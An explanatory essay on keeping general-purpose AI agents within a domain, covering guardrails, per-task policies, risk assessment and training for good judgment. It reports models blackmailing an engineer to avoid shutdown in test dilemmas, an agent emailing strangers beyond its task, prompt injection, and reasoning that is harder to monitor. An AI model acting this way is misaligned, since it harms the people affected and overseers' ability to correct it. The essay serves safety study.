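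A model that judges requests against a long list of rules can also miss violations that it would catch if it checked one rule alone. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Haiku 5.5 an answer that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin. The model found a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it checked a full set of rules that included that one. Such inconsistencies almost always made the judge more lenient, and they became more common in every tested model as the set of rules grew. A developer who adds rules to describe a domain more carefully may therefore weaken the check. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, though training the judge and clarifying the rules did.

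Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by checking the circumstances of a request instead of its meaning. A hospital's software can confirm that the user is a signed-in nurse and that the record belongs to a patient on that nurse's ward. Both conditions are clearly defined and can be checked without the model. These checks keep out strangers and block access to the records of patients on other wards, but they don't restrict what the nurse asks.

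### Inputs that an agent gathers for itself

Verifying a system inside its domain depends on knowing which inputs it will receive. For an agent, the user's request is only the first input. The agent then opens files, reads web pages and receives results from its tools, and what it reads at one step affects what it opens next. The deployer doesn't choose any of this material. If an agent reads 200 documents during a long task, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unlike anything in the tests, the chance that it reads at least one such document is about 18%.

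Some of the input to a general-purpose model may come from an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or an email to redirect an agent that reads it. Random testing gives little protection against this. An agent may pass thousands of trials on ordinary web pages, but an attacker needs only one page that works and can put copies wherever agents are likely to look.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" result during a search, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

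The most promising answer is to leave the inputs open and check each action before it happens. Tiffany and colleagues explain that a fixed set of rules is too blunt for a general-purpose agent. Sending money is right if the user has asked the agent to refund the person who paid them last week, and theft if the user has asked for a summary of their inbox, but a fixed rule has to allow both transfers or forbid both.

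Their system, Sapien, writes a new set of rules for each task:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and the documentation of the tools. It sees no emails or web pages, so planted text can't reach it.
2. It writes a policy that says which tool calls the agent may make and in what order. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to someone who paid the user in the past week, and only for an amount that appears there.
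3. While the agent works, a program compares each proposed call with the policy and the earlier results, and rejects any call that doesn't fit.

To test the policies, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent and checked whether any sequence of permitted calls would carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools. The agents completed nearly as many tasks as without restrictions.

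These are good results under such a harsh assumption, although up to 38% of the attacks on longer tasks remained possible. Sapien in effect gives each request its own small domain. But a language model defines that domain, normally nobody reads the definition before the agent starts, and a vague request produces a loose policy.

### A refusal partway through

A fallback is also harder to design for an agent whose tasks nobody knows in advance. To put a check before every irreversible step, designers need a list of those steps. They can write one for a booking assistant but not for a general-purpose agent, because they don't know which systems it will work on.

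Rejecting a single action is often better than abandoning the task. Sapien notifies the agent when it blocks a call, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish. This helps only if the agent keeps trying. Tiffany and colleagues point out that planted text might lead an agent to give up, and Sapien wouldn't intervene because giving up involves no forbidden call. An agent that quits after deleting old customer records may therefore leave the task half done without having broken any rules.

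### Wide abilities behind a narrow interface

Restricting a general-purpose model to one domain hides its other abilities without removing them, so a single gap in the restriction can expose many of them at once. The main danger of using the runway detector outside its domain is that it will detect runways poorly, but an ordering assistant used outside its domain may write working computer programs, as Chipotle's did.

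General-purpose models make it easy to widen a domain. Extending a weld-inspection model to metal castings takes new photographs and another round of training, and someone will probably test the result. A company can extend a general-purpose booking assistant to hotel complaints by editing one sentence of its prompt, and the answers will look plausible immediately. European law may require a new assessment when the intended purpose of a high-risk system changes, but an edit that small is easy to overlook.

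Permission limits can contain some of the damage. A booking assistant that can't access the internet or run code can still write a harmful program, but it can't execute it. Such limits don't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with dangerous medical advice.

### Fixed forms and narrow services

A fixed form is the most direct way to restore the first two premises. Suppose an airline replaces its text box with a refund form that offers 12 reasons, four fare types, three membership levels and a yes-or-no question about whether the flight has left. The form has 12 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 possible inputs, so staff can check the answer to every one. But a table of answers could then replace the model, as with the three-digit code.

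The model becomes useful again if it fills in the form. It reads the passenger's message and chooses the entries, the passenger confirms or corrects them, and ordinary code decides on the refund. Even a badly misled model can then produce only one of the 288 combinations. A passenger whose problem isn't among the 12 reasons still needs help from a person.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single agent with general goals. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep extending to new tasks. This would help with domain restriction because each service could have its own written domain and tests. If a task fell outside all of these domains, someone would build and test a new service for it instead of getting an untested answer from an old one.

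One difficulty is that services use one another's output as input. A translation service tested on contracts written by lawyers may receive summaries written by another model, and those may change whenever someone updates that model. Errors also add up when a task passes through several services. If it passes through 20 that each work 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, all 20 will work only about 82% of the time.

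Failures across services may not be independent, because 20 services may be 20 copies of the same general-purpose model with different prompts. A wording that causes one to fail may cause the rest to fail, much as two Patriot radars could report the same false missile. Drexler's proposal would give more protection if the services used different models trained differently, but developers would lose much of the saving that makes general-purpose models attractive.

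### Rules on the actions of a narrow agent

Many companies don't need an agent that can do everything. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examines how far they can rely on symbolic guardrails, which are rules that ordinary program code enforces. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the user. The researchers studied an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for electronic medical records. The first two came with written policies, and the researchers had language models generate one for the third, partly from an analysis of possible hazards.

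| Agent | Requirements on its behaviour | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple measures, such as checking the details of a tool call or asking the user for confirmation through fixed code, were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all medical, needed code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

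The researchers then ran the agents with and without guardrails. The full policy was in the agent's prompt in both cases.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
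| Medical records, GPT-5, users trying to cause violations | 62% | – | – |

With guardrails, the rate of such violations is zero because the code rejects every call that breaks one of the rules. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails. The improvements for the car and medical agents were statistically significant, while GPT-5's gain on the airline tasks was one extra task out of 50. The researchers suggest that when a call is rejected, the agent learns from the error message what it did wrong and tries again.

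Newer models would probably break fewer of the rules given only in the prompt, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. The researchers argue that a company at risk of leaking its patient database needs to know whether a leak is impossible, which it can't learn from a lower average rate of violations.

Code couldn't enforce the other 33 requirements. Some concerned tone, invented facts or the order of a conversation, and others needed common sense. The airline's agent, for instance, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The researchers suggest a cruder version that blocks the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would also keep the tool blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". Like the weapons' signatures, the rule is easier to check because it is less closely tied to what matters, which here is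 whether the customer asked for compensation.

Guardrails avoid much of the difficulty with the second and third premises because they hold regardless of what text the agent reads or how its model works. But they guarantee less. An agent that may cancel only the user's own tickets can still cancel the wrong one. Guardrails also need a fixed set of tools and people who know the subject. The researchers left out ten of the enforceable medical requirements because they lacked the medical knowledge to write them, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

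### A written domain for general AI

Road-vehicle engineers deal with an open world by specifying which part of it a vehicle is designed for. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes doing the same for AI in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general model as such, because it has too many applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying "generic" vehicles, and Khlaaf would likewise have developers assess the risks of each intended use of a model separately.

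The proposed domain description has five categories:

- the application, such as finance or human health
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system processes and anyone who is supposed to supervise it
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, from the training data to the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
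- assets that could suffer, such as data, money and equipment

Assessors look for hazards in combinations of these and rate each hazard by its probability and severity. They then add safeguards and repeat the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

This makes the first premise more manageable, since a hospital can describe one use of a model far more easily than a developer can describe every use. It helps much less with the second premise. A vehicle can compare a rainfall reading with a limit, but a running system has no equivalent reading for "human health". Khlaaf also leaves estimating probabilities to future research, noting that the design of a learned model determines how it learns, not what it learns.

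Domain limits are hardest to apply to public chatbots, which have no list of intended uses. A strict proponent could answer that developers shouldn't offer uses that nobody has assessed. That position is consistent, but it would rule out public chatbots in their present form.

### Judgment where instructions run out

A domain restriction tries to keep a model out of situations its instructions don't cover, whereas OpenAI wants to prepare its models for them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, introduces a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to exercise judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

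An assistant can stay inside its domain and still let a user down. Suppose a passenger asks a booking assistant for a seat change and mentions that her young son is travelling alone on a flight the airline has just cancelled. Looking after a stranded child may not be on anyone's list of tasks, but a good employee would respond to the news, and an assistant that only changes the seat fails the passenger.

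*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Spec makes most rules defaults that developers and users can change, and keeps firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within those applications, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). But OpenAI trains its models to respect these boundaries, and training gives a weaker assurance than code that rejects a forbidden action.

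Khlaaf objects to treating good values as a form of safety. In safety engineering, a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone, because they overlooked a hazard or because their intention was harmful. On this view, good values are one requirement among others, and someone still has to look for hazards.

Testing judgment in cases that nobody foresaw is also hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI describes its published set of compliance tests as small compared with the scope of the Spec. Those tests cover only text conversations, and the company measures the behaviour of agents internally. Constantin reports that OpenAI also acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

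Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check its judgment. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How far trained good behaviour carries

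Judgment helps a model in an unlisted situation only if what it learned in training carries over to that situation, and often it doesn't. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that the company's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives a detailed example. When Anthropic tested Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened mainly because the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training had worked well enough for chatbots but didn't carry over to agents that could send emails.

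Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, using only responses in which the model behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples, to about 1%. But training directly on these dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, so a developer who looked only at that result would have thought the problem was solved. Yet the model misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

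The same researchers also found training that carried over widely. One training set consisted of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, with no tools and no threat to the model. It worked about as well on the blackmail-style tests as the largest set of direct examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced the best overall result in the separate audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

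Two other methods helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations made the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improve faster, even though it had no use for the tools. Variety in the training seems to have mattered, as it did when other researchers trained models to refuse off-subject requests.

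In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report further encouraging results. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of training, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so researchers could check whether a method was working, which they couldn't do for a situation nobody has thought of.

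Trained good behaviour is therefore also reliable only within some domain, but nobody has specified that domain, and no monitor detects when an input falls outside it. The advice experiment shows that developers can make the domain much larger than the training examples suggest. But Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action that their tests don't detect, and they don't treat Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on the dilemmas as a guarantee. An airline could reasonably let such a model decide how to help the mother of a stranded child and still have ordinary code check every refund.
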